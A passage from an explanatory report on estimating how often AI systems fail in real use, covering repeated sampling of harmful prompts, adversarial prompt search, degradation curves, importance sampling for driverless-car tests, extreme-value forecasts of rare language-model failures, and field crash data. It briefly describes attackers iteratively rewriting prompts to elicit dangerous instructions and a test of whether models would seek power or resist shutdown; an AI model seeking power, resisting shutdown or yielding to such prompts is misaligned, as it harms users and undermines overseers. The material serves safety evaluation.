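Repeating each prompt reveals which ones fail only occasionally. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 14% chance of failing at least once in three tries and a 99% chance in 100 tries. For every model, the share of prompts without any failures was lower in the deep test than in the shallow one, but that would happen even if the model behaved identically in both.

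The method gives a failure rate for these particular prompts and this setting. Broadwater multiplies that rate by 100,000 queries to predict about 19,500 failures for Gemma and 7,800 for GPT-OSS. These predictions would be right for 100,000 requests like those in the benchmark, but ordinary users seldom send such requests.

### Where the comparison with hardware breaks down

Repeatedly sampling a language model packs a lot of use into a short time, like testing a washing machine by running it many times a day. It doesn't bring the model closer to failure, as 1,000 hours in an oven would a chip, because answering a prompt leaves the model unchanged as long as each conversation starts afresh. Both repeated sampling and the washing machine test assume that the faster pace doesn't change the outcome of each trial. An agent that remembers earlier attempts would violate this assumption, as would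 a busy service that handles requests differently under load.

A model's temperature is a software setting, though it resembles the temperature of a test oven. At each step, the model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score z, and the software picks one with probability proportional to exp(z/T). This formula resembles the Arrhenius equation, which explains the name. Suppose an answer can start with only two tokens, one leading to refusal and the other to compliance, and the refusal token scores 3 points higher. The odds of compliance are then about 1 to 400 at temperature 0.5 and 1 to 20 at temperature 1, which looks like an acceleration factor of 20. But if the compliance token scores higher, the model complies every time at temperature 0, and raising the temperature makes it refuse more often. A set of prompts will usually contain both kinds, and a full answer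 involves hundreds of such choices, so there is no general law for how the failure rate should change with temperature.

Raising the temperature did not affect failure rates consistently. In Broadwater's preliminary runs, Gemma's failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. In the main experiment, GPT-OSS's rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8, while the other models' rates hardly changed. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small models, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Verdicts were less consistent at higher temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, 5% of prompts received different verdicts across the five seeds at temperature 0, compared with 24% at temperature 1. Yet the models complied least often at temperature 1, possibly because more of their answers were incoherent. A developer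 who knows the temperature customers will get should test at that temperature, since extrapolating from another has no benefit.

Some of the apparent instability comes from the judge. When Larsen had a different judge grade the same Llama answers, the share of prompts with inconsistent verdicts fell from 32% to 27%. A tester can measure this noise by having the judge grade the same answers twice.

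The most serious problem for a safety claim is that answers to one prompt, like conversations with one person, tend to succeed or fail together. If ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between prompts, and each prompt gets n answers, then N answers are worth about

N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, a model's 9,000 answers to Broadwater's 90 prompts at temperature 0 are worth 9,000/50.5, or about 178. Endless repetition would only raise this to 180. At temperature 0, ρ may well be higher, since Larsen found that between 88% and 95% of prompts, depending on the model, received the same verdict with all five seeds. The large figure is still the right one for a claim about those 90 prompts alone. For a claim about prompts of that kind in general, the tester should use the small one.

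Adding new prompts to a laboratory test will usually do more to validate a safety claim than repeating existing ones, but new prompts take someone's time to write. Repetition is the cheapest way to enlarge the test. Broadwater estimates that raising the number of answers from 3 to 50 for each of 225 prompts costs less than a dollar per model. Repetition is worthwhile when a particular prompt matters, for example because thousands of customers send it or because an attacker can keep retrying it. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts.

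### Searching for the worst case

Attackers usually rewrite a request, look at the answer and rewrite it again. Safety testers do the same, by hand or with another model. This adversarial search is the AI counterpart of shaking a prototype until it breaks. If the search succeeds, it proves that the system can fail in that way, and the developer can then look for the cause and fix it.

Adaptive testing doesn't yield a failure rate, because each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones. If a tester gets dangerous instructions out of a chatbot on the 500th rewrite of a prompt, the failure rate is not 1 in 500, since someone who starts from the successful wording may succeed at once, while an ordinary customer may never write anything like it. Broadwater likewise objects that adaptive attacks reveal weaknesses in particular prompts without showing how often failures occur.

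A search that finds no failures is even easier to misread. If one tester tries 10,000 rewrites without producing a failure, the rule of three doesn't justify a bound of 3 in 10,000, because the tester's guesses are related rather than independent. A more skilful tester might find a failure within ten attempts.

Testers can use search to rank systems if they run the same attack on each one with the same number of attempts. The ranking holds only for that attack, and it is unfair if the testers developed the attack on one of the systems. Once a search has found a failure, a tester can send the successful prompt a few hundred more times to measure how reliably it works. Estimating how often real users will come across such prompts requires either field data or an extrapolation from the worst results of ordinary tests.

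### Measuring a degradation curve

A tester can make conditions gradually harder, from ordinary use toward the worst case, by blurring images in fixed increments, driving a car through increasingly thick artificial fog, or giving an agent tasks of 10, 20 and 40 steps. Plotting the failure rate at each level gives a degradation curve. This is the closest AI counterpart to heating a chip in an oven. Chip testers can use the Arrhenius equation to relate temperature to failure, but nobody has an equivalent for fog or long conversations, so AI testers have to measure the relationship between stress and failure themselves.

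A stress sweep is a series of tests at increasing severity. The developer first chooses a condition that causes failures in real use, and should measure it on a scale that can also be recorded in the field, such as visibility in metres. "Blur level 3" is a poor unit if nobody can say which customers' photographs have it. Human impressions are also a poor scale, since people could hardly see the difference made by the scanner upgrade that multiplied the mammography AI's recalls. Everything except the chosen condition should stay the same at each level, including the system version and the judge.

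Suppose the pharmacy chain suspects its chatbot of making more dosing errors late in a conversation. The testers insert a dosing question after 10, 30, 50 or 70 messages of ordinary chat. They count errors per question rather than per conversation, because longer conversations contain more answers and so more chances to fail. They draw the questions at random from the same large pool for every length, so that only the length differs. The results below are invented, and all rates are per 10,000 questions.

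| Earlier messages | Questions | Errors | Observed rate | Fitted rate | 95% interval for fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8,000 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.1 to 6.6 |
| 30 | 4,000 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 5.8 to 19 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 9 | 45 | 41 | 29 to 60 |
| 70 | 1,000 | 16 | 160 | 164 | 105 to 257 |

The fitted rates come from a simple curve, in which the logarithm of the failure rate rises in a straight line with the number of messages x:

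ln(rate) = a + b·x

A statistics program finds the values of a and b that make the observed errors most probable, treating the errors as independent random events. Here b is 0.069, so the error rate doubles about every 10 messages (95% interval 8 to 14). The acceleration factor between 10 and 70 messages is 62, but its interval runs from 20 to about 190, even though the test included 15,000 questions.

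The curve also improves the estimate at 10 messages, where the chain recorded only two errors. Those two errors alone give a 95% interval of 0.3 to 9.0 per 10,000. The fitted curve narrows this to between 1.1 and 6.6 because it also uses the 29 errors from longer conversations, but the narrower interval is valid only if the curve has the right shape.

To see how much the curve's shape matters, suppose the chain had skipped the test at 10 messages. Another reasonable curve makes the rate proportional to a power of x, so that doubling the length always multiplies the rate by the same amount. Both curves fit the results at 30, 50 and 70 messages well. At 10 messages, the original curve predicts 2.8 errors per 10,000 questions and the power curve predicts 0.23, a twelvefold difference that neither curve's interval would reflect. For the 8,000 questions at 10 messages, the curves predict 2.2 and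 0.2 errors respectively. Under the power curve, the probability of two errors would be only about 1.5%.

That is why more than half the questions were at the mildest level. An equal split would have put only 3,750 questions there, and the curves would have predicted 1.0 and 0.1 errors, too few to tell them apart, even though the split would have produced more errors in total and about the same interval at 10 messages. Meeker and colleagues also list equal allocation among the pitfalls of hardware tests. In one test that Escobar and Meeker describe, engineers put 100 of 165 electronic devices at 40°C, where 10 failed, and only 15 at 80°C, where 14 failed. None of the 30 devices at the normal 10°C failed. AI developers have an advantage because running a chatbot through thousands of ordinary conversations takes hours, not years.

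The intervals in the table are for 15,000 different questions. If the testers had reused 100 questions many times, the intervals would be too narrow, for the same reason as with repeated prompts. A method called the bootstrap corrects this by resampling whole questions. A program draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the results for each question drawn and fits the curve again. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the fitted rates form the interval. Broadwater used the bootstrap to compare temperatures.

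The chain should also read the 31 errors before trusting the curve. If the errors after 10 messages come from misread leaflets, while most of those after 70 come from forgetting that the patient is a child, the two kinds need separate curves, just as the corroded contacts and leaking seals needed separate factors. If the software deletes old messages once a conversation passes 60, the error rate may jump at that point, and a smooth curve through all four levels would be wrong on both sides of it. Extra tests at 55 and 65 messages would show the jump. A model may also recognise 70 messages of scripted chat as a test and behave differently, and further tests with the same script can't rule this out.

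Systems can be ranked by their degradation curves, but the ranking may depend on the test level. A rival chatbot that made 20 errors per 10,000 questions at every conversation length would be much worse than the chain's chatbot after 10 messages and much better after 70. Which chatbot makes fewer errors overall depends on how many questions customers ask at each stage of a conversation.

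## Converting laboratory results into expected field rates

In the pharmacy chain's stress sweep, the chatbot made 31 errors on 15,000 dosing questions, or 20.7 per 10,000. Customers would see a lower rate, because the testers asked nearly half their questions deep into long conversations, which customers rarely do. To estimate the field rate, a chip maker would divide the test result by an acceleration factor from a physical law. The chain has no such law, so it needs to know how customers use the chatbot.

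### Reweighting by real use

Reweighting predicts the field rate using the earlier formula for the overall rate, p₁λ₁ + p₂λ₂ + … + pₖλₖ, with the failure rates λ from the laboratory and the shares p from records of real use. Suppose the chain wants to drop its limit of 20 messages per conversation. It runs a pilot without the limit and records when in a conversation customers ask each of 1,000 dosing questions.

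| Earlier messages | Errors per 10,000 questions in the test | Share of questions in the pilot | Adds to field rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 | 2.5 | 85% | 2.1 |
| About 30 | 10 | 10% | 1.0 |
| About 50 | 45 | 4% | 1.8 |
| About 70 | 160 | 1% | 1.6 |
| All | 20.7 | 100% | 6.5 |

The test error rate was therefore about three times the field rate. The shares must be calculated from questions because the error rates are per question. If one conversation in ten contains a dosing question, a rate of 6.5 errors per 10,000 questions becomes 0.65 per 10,000 conversations, below the chain's target of 1.

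The calculation assumes that customers' questions in each stratum are as hard as the testers' questions. This assumption can easily be wrong, because a customer who has already written 70 messages may be confused or ill, and the scripted chat reproduced only the length of the conversation.

### How errors in the profile carry over

Both the shares and the failure rates are estimates. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, combine their uncertainties, assuming that all the estimates are independent:

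variance of field rate = sum over strata of [λ² · Var(p) + p² · Var(λ) + Var(p) · Var(λ)]

In the first term, uncertainty about a share matters most where the system fails often, and in the second, uncertainty about a failure rate matters most where use is heavy. For the chain, the three terms are 0.34, 3.03 and 0.03, in squared errors per 10,000 questions. The standard deviation is the square root of their sum, or 1.84, and the 95% upper bound is 6.5 + 1.645 × 1.84 = 9.6 errors per 10,000 questions. That is 0.96 per 10,000 conversations, just inside the target. The bound is rough because the calculation treats small counts as normally distributed. Two thirds of the variance comes from the mildest level, where the test recorded only two errors, so the chain would gain most by asking more questions there.

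The profile can matter more than its tenth of the variance suggests, because the formula covers only random sampling error in a pilot of 1,000 questions. Suppose the volunteers had shorter conversations than ordinary customers do, and the true share of questions after 70 messages is 4% instead of 1%, with the extra three points taken from the shortest conversations. The field rate is then 11.3 per 10,000 questions, well above the upper bound. A larger pilot with the same kind of volunteers would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

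A more useful check is to calculate how wrong the profile would have to be for the chain to miss its target. Each percentage point of questions that moves from the mildest level to the harshest adds about 1.6 errors per 10,000 questions. If the measured error rates are right, the chain misses its target once about 3.2% of dosing questions come after 70 messages. The chain can track that share after launch.

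### Dividing the input space into cells

Reweighting needs strata, which are hard to list for an image classifier. Zhao, Huang and colleagues instead divide the space of possible inputs into very small cells. They observe that in image collections, two pictures of different things always differ by at least some minimum distance in their pixels. If a cell is smaller than that distance, every input in it should have the same correct label.

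The method estimates two numbers for each cell. The first is the probability that the classifier mislabels a random input from the cell. This is a measure of local robustness that also requires the label to be correct, because a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust but useless. The second is the cell's share of real use, estimated by spreading each recorded input into a small smooth hill, adding up the hills, and taking the height at the centre of the cell. This step needs no labels, so ordinary logs are enough. Multiplying the two numbers for each cell and adding the results gives the expected failure rate.

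The main demonstration used points on a square as inputs and divided the square into 62,500 cells. The plain average of the cells' failure rates was 0.30%, and weighting the cells by use raised it to 0.49%. Most errors lay near the boundary between the two classes, where most of the inputs also fell.

However, the classifier mislabelled 1.8% of ordinary test points, nearly four times the rate the model predicted. Both figures estimate the same error rate if the test points follow the profile, as the method assumes. The gap may come from how the method treats empty cells, which have no recorded inputs. Zhao, Huang and colleagues give each empty cell the label the classifier chooses most often there, so where the classifier is consistently wrong, the method counts its answers as correct.

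The published upper bound is also only slightly above the estimate, at 0.4899% against 0.4891%. The calculation seems to use the variance where the formula calls for its square root, which would give an upper bound of 0.88%. Assuming that errors in different cells are independent narrows the bound further. If 62,500 cells contribute equally and each is off by 10% in a random direction, the errors nearly cancel and the total is off by about 0.04%. But if all the records came from one unusual week, the errors may share a direction, and the total can be off by 10%. Zhao, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is hard to justify and assume it mainly to keep the mathematics manageable.

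Real images are harder to handle because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 250 divisions along each axis, 2 dimensions give 62,500 cells and 8 dimensions give about 15 billion billion. For two standard collections of small images, the researchers therefore compressed each picture to 8 or 16 numbers and examined only the most heavily used cells. They suggest covering perhaps 99% of use this way and assuming the worst about the rest. This is cautious, but if every input in the remaining 1% counts as a failure, the bound can never fall below 1%, which is a hundred times the pharmacy's target. Dong and colleagues later extended the model and tried it on underwater robots and a ground vehicle.

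### Testing mostly in dangerous conditions

Crashes depend on continuous quantities such as speed and distance, and almost all of the danger may lie in a small corner of them. A tester who draws situations at random will rarely visit that corner. With importance sampling, the tester visits it often and gives each result a weight to correct for this. The weight is a likelihood ratio:

L(x) = f(x) / f*(x)

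Here f(x) is the probability of situation x in real use, f*(x) is its probability in the test, and a test of situation x has weight f(x)/f*(x). After n tests, the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the tests that ended in failure, divided by n. This estimate is right on average because each failing situation turns up with probability f*(x) and has weight f(x)/f*(x), so it contributes f(x), as it would in real use.

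Suppose 1 in 1,000 vehicles that cut in front of a driverless car do so very closely, and the car crashes in 10% of those cases and in no others, so the true rate is 1 crash in 10,000 cut-ins. A tester runs 1,000 simulated cut-ins and makes half of them close. The tester then weights each close cut-in by its frequency in the field divided by its frequency in the test, which is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 50 end in a crash, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary random sampling would need about 500,000 cut-ins for the same precision.

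The tester must know f, which requires good records of how often close cut-ins happen. The test must also assign a nonzero probability to every situation in which the system can fail.

### How a few weights ruin an estimate

Now suppose the car also crashes in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary cut-ins, perhaps because it misjudges motorcycles. The true crash rate is then 2 in 10,000. The tester runs only 500 ordinary cut-ins and has a 95% chance of seeing no crash among them. If none occurs, the estimate stays near 1 in 10,000, half the true rate, and the test results don't reveal the error.

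In the other 5% of tests, ordinary cut-ins do produce a crash, usually just one. An ordinary cut-in has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, so this one crash counts as much as 1,000 crashes in close cut-ins. It raises the estimate to about 21 in 10,000, ten times the true rate. The method is still right on average over many tests, but the estimate from any single test is far too low or far too high.

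A tester can detect the second case by calculating how many equally weighted failures the results are worth:

effective number of failures = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Fifty crashes with a weight of 0.002 and one with a weight of 2 give an effective sample size of only 1.1. An estimate that changes slowly and then jumps is another warning sign. Neither check helps if the important failure never occurred during testing.

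In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) use defensive sampling. At a dangerous moment, their program draws another vehicle's next move from natural behaviour with probability ε, and otherwise from a distribution that favours dangerous moves. The probability of drawing any given move, f*, is therefore at least ε times its natural probability, f, so the move's weight, f/f*, cannot exceed 1/ε, which is 2 when ε is one half.

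But a drive contains many moves, and its weight is the product of all their weights. If each of 20 moves has a weight of either 2 or ½, the products range from about a millionth to a million. Importance sampling therefore quickly loses efficiency as more moves are altered, so Feng and colleagues alter as few as possible. At each moment, their program scores every nearby vehicle's possible moves by how common they are and how likely they are to cause a crash. It then alters the move of at most one vehicle, and only if the danger is real. In their highway simulations, this changed fewer than 2% of the surrounding vehicles' moves.

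### Savings claimed for driverless cars

In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) applied importance sampling to cut-ins. They fitted curves to the gaps and times to collision in about 174,000 recorded lane changes in which the gap to the car behind was closing. Then they shifted these curves to make dangerous cut-ins more frequent, but drew the speeds of the vehicles cutting in from the records unchanged. To find a good shift, they repeatedly simulated a batch of cut-ins and moved the curves towards those that had ended in a crash. The ideal test would contain only crashes, all with the same weight, but designing it would require knowing the crash rate in advance.

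Estimating the crash rate took 4,020 simulated miles instead of 47.1 million, for a modest target precision of within 20% at 80% confidence. Much of the reduction came from leaving out the uneventful driving between cut-ins. For conflicts, in which the vehicles merely came too close, the reported reduction was about 2,800-fold in miles but 16-fold in cut-ins, from 5,900 to 364. The 2,800-fold figure is a fair comparison with driving on real roads, while the 16-fold figure measures what the likelihood ratios added to a simulator that could already skip uneventful driving. The simulated car was a simple model, with emergency braking that approximated a 2011 Volvo's.

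Feng and colleagues simulated whole stretches of highway traffic and cut the number of tests needed by a factor of about 500 for one driving program and 6,000 for another. The second program crashed in 4.6% of the altered tests. They estimated that it would crash once in 1.5 million miles of natural traffic, so crashes were nearly 300,000 times as common in the tests. The number of tests fell by a much smaller factor because the crashes had very unequal weights in the estimate.

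A later version of the method, published by the same group in *Nature* in 2023, trains the simulated drivers only on the dangerous moments in traffic data. The researchers drove a real car on test tracks and fed it virtual traffic. The University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports that this reduced the test miles required by 99.99%, a factor of 10,000. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) puts the speed-up at between 1,000 and 100,000 times. The figure varies because the saving is larger for cars that crash less often.

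### What a simulated crash rate leaves out

TeraSim is a traffic simulator that builds on this work. Sun and colleagues used it to test Autoware, an open-source driving program, in about 6,000 runs. They estimated that Autoware crashes 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, or once every 240 miles. They put the average human driver's rate at one crash every 540,000 miles, about 2,000 times lower.

The simulation left out perception. Autoware's planning software received the true positions of all surrounding objects and the true state of the traffic lights, so it could not overlook a pedestrian or misread a signal. The estimate therefore covers only crashes that happen with perfect perception. Including camera errors would probably raise the estimate.

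Other simplifications could push the figure either way, depending on how realistically the simulated drivers react to a robot. In one crash that Sun and colleagues describe, a vehicle cut in sharply, Autoware braked to a stop and then pulled away very slowly, and the vehicle behind hit it. An attentive human might have stopped in time. If the simulated drivers are less forgiving than real ones, the simulator will produce too many such collisions. A factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error, so the result is good evidence that Autoware's planning has serious weaknesses, but much weaker evidence that it would crash every 240 miles on a real road.

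### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

Importance sampling still requires some failures in the test data. A chatbot may answer thousands of test prompts without failing and then receive millions of prompts after launch. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures after launch from each test prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability, p. A prompt that produced a safe answer in the test may still produce a harmful one once in 10,000 attempts. The largest p among n prompts tends to grow with n, and their method extrapolates that growth.

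They first turn each probability into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and has no upper limit, which makes it easier to extrapolate than a probability that can't exceed 1. The next step uses extreme value theory, the mathematics of record floods and heat waves. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three kinds of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the kind called Gumbel. For a Gumbel distribution with position μ and spread β, the probability of exceeding a score x is

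S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β))

When x is large, the inner term e^(−(x−μ)/β) is tiny. For any tiny number ε, 1 − e^(−ε) is almost equal to ε, so the formula simplifies to

ln S(x) ≈ −(x − μ)/β

This is a straight line. To find the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, set S(x) to 1/n:

x = μ + β · ln n

Inverting the score gives −ln p = e^(−μ) · n^(−β), so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by 10^(−β). The straight line only has to hold for the highest scores, so the scores of ordinary prompts don't have to follow a Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test.

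Suppose a tester tries 1,000 prompts. The tenth most dangerous, which marks the top 1 in 100, has an elicitation probability of 0.01%. The most dangerous, which marks the top 1 in 1,000, has an elicitation probability of 0.1%. For simplicity, the tester draws the line through these two points alone.

| Prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
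| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2% |

When the number of prompts grows from 100 to 1,000, −ln p falls by a quarter, where p is the failure probability of the most dangerous prompt. The forecast assumes that −ln p falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase. This makes the forecast sensitive to the measured probabilities it starts from. If the most dangerous of the 1,000 test prompts had a failure probability of 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be about 6% instead of 2%.

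The expected field failure rate is the average failure probability, p, over all prompts, including the forecast ones, rather than the worst prompt's probability. The chance of at least one failure among n prompts is 1 minus the product of all the values of (1 − p), which can be high even when every p is low.

### How good the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four models from Anthropic, two of them base models without safety training. They had another model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 requests for dangerous information. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve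 to all the scores.

On average, forecasts were off by a factor of about 50. Those that missed by more than a factor of ten must typically have been off by a factor in the thousands, even if all the others were off by nearly ten. In many of these misses, the predicted and actual probabilities were both tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. But that is little reassurance to a developer who cares about a one-in-a-million failure.

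Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a program can calculate directly. A smaller experiment instead sampled many full answers and checked them for a telltale keyword, and its forecasts were more accurate, typically within a factor of 1.5. When no prompt in the test worked more than half the time but one in the larger set did, the method predicted that such a prompt would appear in 75% of cases. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, though a model's choice between two options may be weak evidence of how it acts as an agent.

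No one has proved that the Gumbel curve is the right one. Jones and colleagues justify it by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. A tester can at least check it by forecasting from the first 100 prompts to the full 1,000 before forecasting beyond that. If the ten highest scores bend away from the line, the forecast is not very reliable.

The most important assumption is that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. This was true in these experiments because the researchers divided one large pool of prompts at random, so the success rates are for the most favourable case. If a trick that makes the chatbot in the example fail half the time spreads online after launch, and 1 in 1,000 prompts uses it, the trick alone would cause about 50 failures among 100,000 prompts. The forecast failure rate for even the worst prompt was only 2%.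 Attackers look for such tricks. The method suits a stable group of ordinary users much better, especially if the tester draws prompts from recent logs.

### Finding the probability for a single prompt

The Gumbel method requires the elicitation probability of each dangerous prompt, and measuring a one-in-a-million probability by repeated sampling takes millions of answers. Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling to reduce the number of answers needed, and several groups worked on the problem in 2026.

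*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes sampling answers from a second model that fails more readily than the original. The weight of an answer is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the second. Failures that the second model rarely produces, but the original produces more often, can have enormous weights. The estimate may then become unreliable even though the test produces many failures. Long answers make this worse because their weights multiply the probability ratios of hundreds of words.

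*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that 1,000 weighted answers per prompt gave about the same estimates as 10,000 ordinary ones for most prompts on a benchmark of harmful requests. Weighting is useful because it reduces the number of answers needed, but this comparison can confirm the estimates only for failures common enough to appear in 10,000 ordinary answers. A failure with a probability of one in a million would usually not appear in them at all.

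Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid using the second model. Their program generates many answers with the original model, pausing at intervals to shift computation towards the unfinished answers that seem, from the model's internal activity, to be heading for a failure. In the simplest scheme of this kind, the program might replace one such answer with four copies, each with a quarter of its weight, and continue them separately. If the program predicts failures poorly, it wastes computation but doesn't bias the result, as long as the weights add up correctly.

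These estimates start from a fixed prompt. To get a field rate, a developer must still average over the prompts that people send, so the result again depends on the operational profile. Searching over prompts is harder still. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for the rarest behaviours, importance sampling over inputs often finds no triggering input and then returns an estimate of zero. A safety claim should treat that zero as no result. The paper also argues for judging estimation methods by the consequences of their errors, because an underestimate hides a real failure while an overestimate wastes auditors' time.

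### A field condition absent from the test

All of these conversions fail when customers or roads introduce a condition that was missing from the test. The reweighting formula then has a share of use for that condition but no failure rate to multiply it by. The Gumbel line extrapolates the tail of the prompts that the tester sampled, so it does not cover a new kind of prompt, which has its own tail.

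With importance sampling, it can be hard to notice that a test omits a condition found in real use. If the tester's model of real use includes the condition but the test never draws it, the average weight over all tests will be below 1, which reveals the mistake. If the model omits the condition too, the average is 1 and every check passes. Feng and colleagues built their natural traffic from records of highway driving in daylight on dry roads. However many miles of rainy nights a program simulated with that traffic, the other drivers would still behave as people do in daylight on dry roads.

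A developer can limit its estimate of the errors from untested conditions only by assuming that the chatbot fails whenever they occur. Suppose the pharmacy chain's app starts to accept photographs of medicine labels, which the test did not include. None of the 1,000 dosing questions in the pilot came with a photograph. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of dosing questions could still include one, and if the chatbot got all of those wrong, they would add 30 errors per 10,000 questions, three times the upper bound for everything the chain did test. The chain can block photographs or test them before launch, but for conditions that nobody has thought of, it has to wait for the first reports from customers.

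## Collecting field data that can support a claim

Customers' reports show the pharmacy chain what can go wrong but not how often. Ten complaints in a month could come from 10,000 conversations or from a million, and the number also depends on how many customers notice an error and report it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction for driverless cars: incident reports help people watch for safety problems, while studies that also measure exposure give stronger evidence for comparisons. Even then, the roads and operating conditions have to match.

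### What to record

A good field record lets an outsider recompute the failure rate in each stratum and see what the figure leaves out.

| The record needs | For the pharmacy's chatbot | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed definition of failure | The two pharmacists' rule from the claim | A stricter reviewer makes the chatbot look worse |
| Exposure in each stratum | Length and topic of every conversation, including those without errors | Nobody can tell a change of mix from a change in the chatbot |
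| The system version | Model, instructions, search and filter | Months of good results from an old version hide a new one's errors |
| A known reporting threshold | A rule for which suspected errors staff must log | A new rule looks like a change in safety |
| An estimate of missed failures | The share of planted errors that reviewers catch | The rate is too low by an unknown amount |

Exposure is easy to lose, because nobody investigates the conversations that go well.

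Definitions sometimes need revision after real cases come in. In October 2024, Waymo began counting crashes in which someone reported an injury of unknown severity, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). It also added a crash in which a minibike slid into one of its cars after the rider had fallen off. The car hadn't caused the rider's injury, but police databases would count such a crash for a human driver. Waymo applied the new rule to its earlier crashes so that old and new figures stayed comparable.

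A change in the reporting threshold is harder to correct for. Until June 2025, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, required operators of driverless cars to report crashes with any property damage. It now exempts many injury-free crashes with damage of $1,000 or less, but not single-vehicle crashes or those in which the driverless car was the striking vehicle. The number of reported crashes could therefore fall in mid-2025 even if the driving did not change. Waymo stopped comparing that total with human crashes because no human crash data follow the same rule. Operators must still report crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, so those data series continue.

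### Correcting for imperfect detection

Two pharmacists can't read a million conversations, so the chain has another language model flag suspected errors. This grader misses some errors and flags some good conversations. Let π be the true share of conversations with an error, s the grader's sensitivity (the share of real errors that it flags) and f its false positive rate (the share of good conversations that it flags). The share of all conversations that it flags is then

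q = s·π + f·(1 − π)

and solving for π gives

π = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 contains an error, s is 90% and f is 1%. In a million conversations, the grader flags 90 of the 100 real errors and 9,999 good conversations, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 is real. If the chain counted every flag as a failure, it would report about 100 times the true rate. The formula recovers the true rate, since (0.010089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.0001.

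The formula needs an almost exact value of f. If the true false positive rate is 1.02% and the chain believes it is 1%, the formula gives 3.2 errors per 10,000 instead of 1. If the true rate is 0.98%, it gives a negative rate. The pharmacists would have to check about a million good conversations to measure f with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, which is still as large as the failure rate.

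It is much cheaper to have them check the flags. The estimate is then

number of failures = flags × precision / sensitivity

where precision is the share of flags that are real. If the pharmacists check 1,000 of the 10,089 flags at random and confirm 9, the estimate is 101 failures in the million conversations. Nine is a small number, though, and its 95% interval stretches the estimate from about 46 to 190. A chain close to its limit should check all the flags, which is still only 1% of the reading.

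Sensitivity is harder to measure because the 10 missed errors are among nearly 990,000 unflagged conversations. The pharmacists would have to read about 99,000 of those to find one. The practical substitute is to plant known errors and count how many the grader catches. If it catches 36 of 40, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval from 76% to 97%. The estimate is valid only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

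Complaints offer a check on that assumption. Suppose customers complain about 20 errors that the pharmacists confirm, and the grader had flagged only 12 of them. Its sensitivity then looks more like 60%. The true figure may be lower, since customers mostly notice glaring errors, which should be easy for a grader to flag.

### How Waymo counts crashes

Waymo's safety data hub covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026. Its crash data comes from the reports Waymo must file with NHTSA, and outsiders can download the list of crashes and check it. NHTSA doesn't require operators to report mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other operators don't, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a research summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

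The federal reports include many minor collisions. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. The hub therefore focuses on more serious outcomes that also appear in human crash records. An "any-injury-reported" crash is one in which anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo car, reports an injury, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo also counts crashes in which an airbag deploys or the police record an incapacitating or fatal injury, as separate categories.

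The human benchmark has to use the same unit as the fleet's crash rate. Waymo's rate counts its own vehicles in crashes, so it should be compared with the human rate of crashed vehicles. American police recorded 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022 but only 1.9 crashes, because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. A fleet that drove exactly like people would look almost twice as dangerous as human drivers if its rate were compared with the 1.9.

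NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Dividing the police-reported rate for human drivers by 0.68 corrects for this and raises the rate by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities. It does not adjust the rates of airbag deployments or serious injuries for underreporting.

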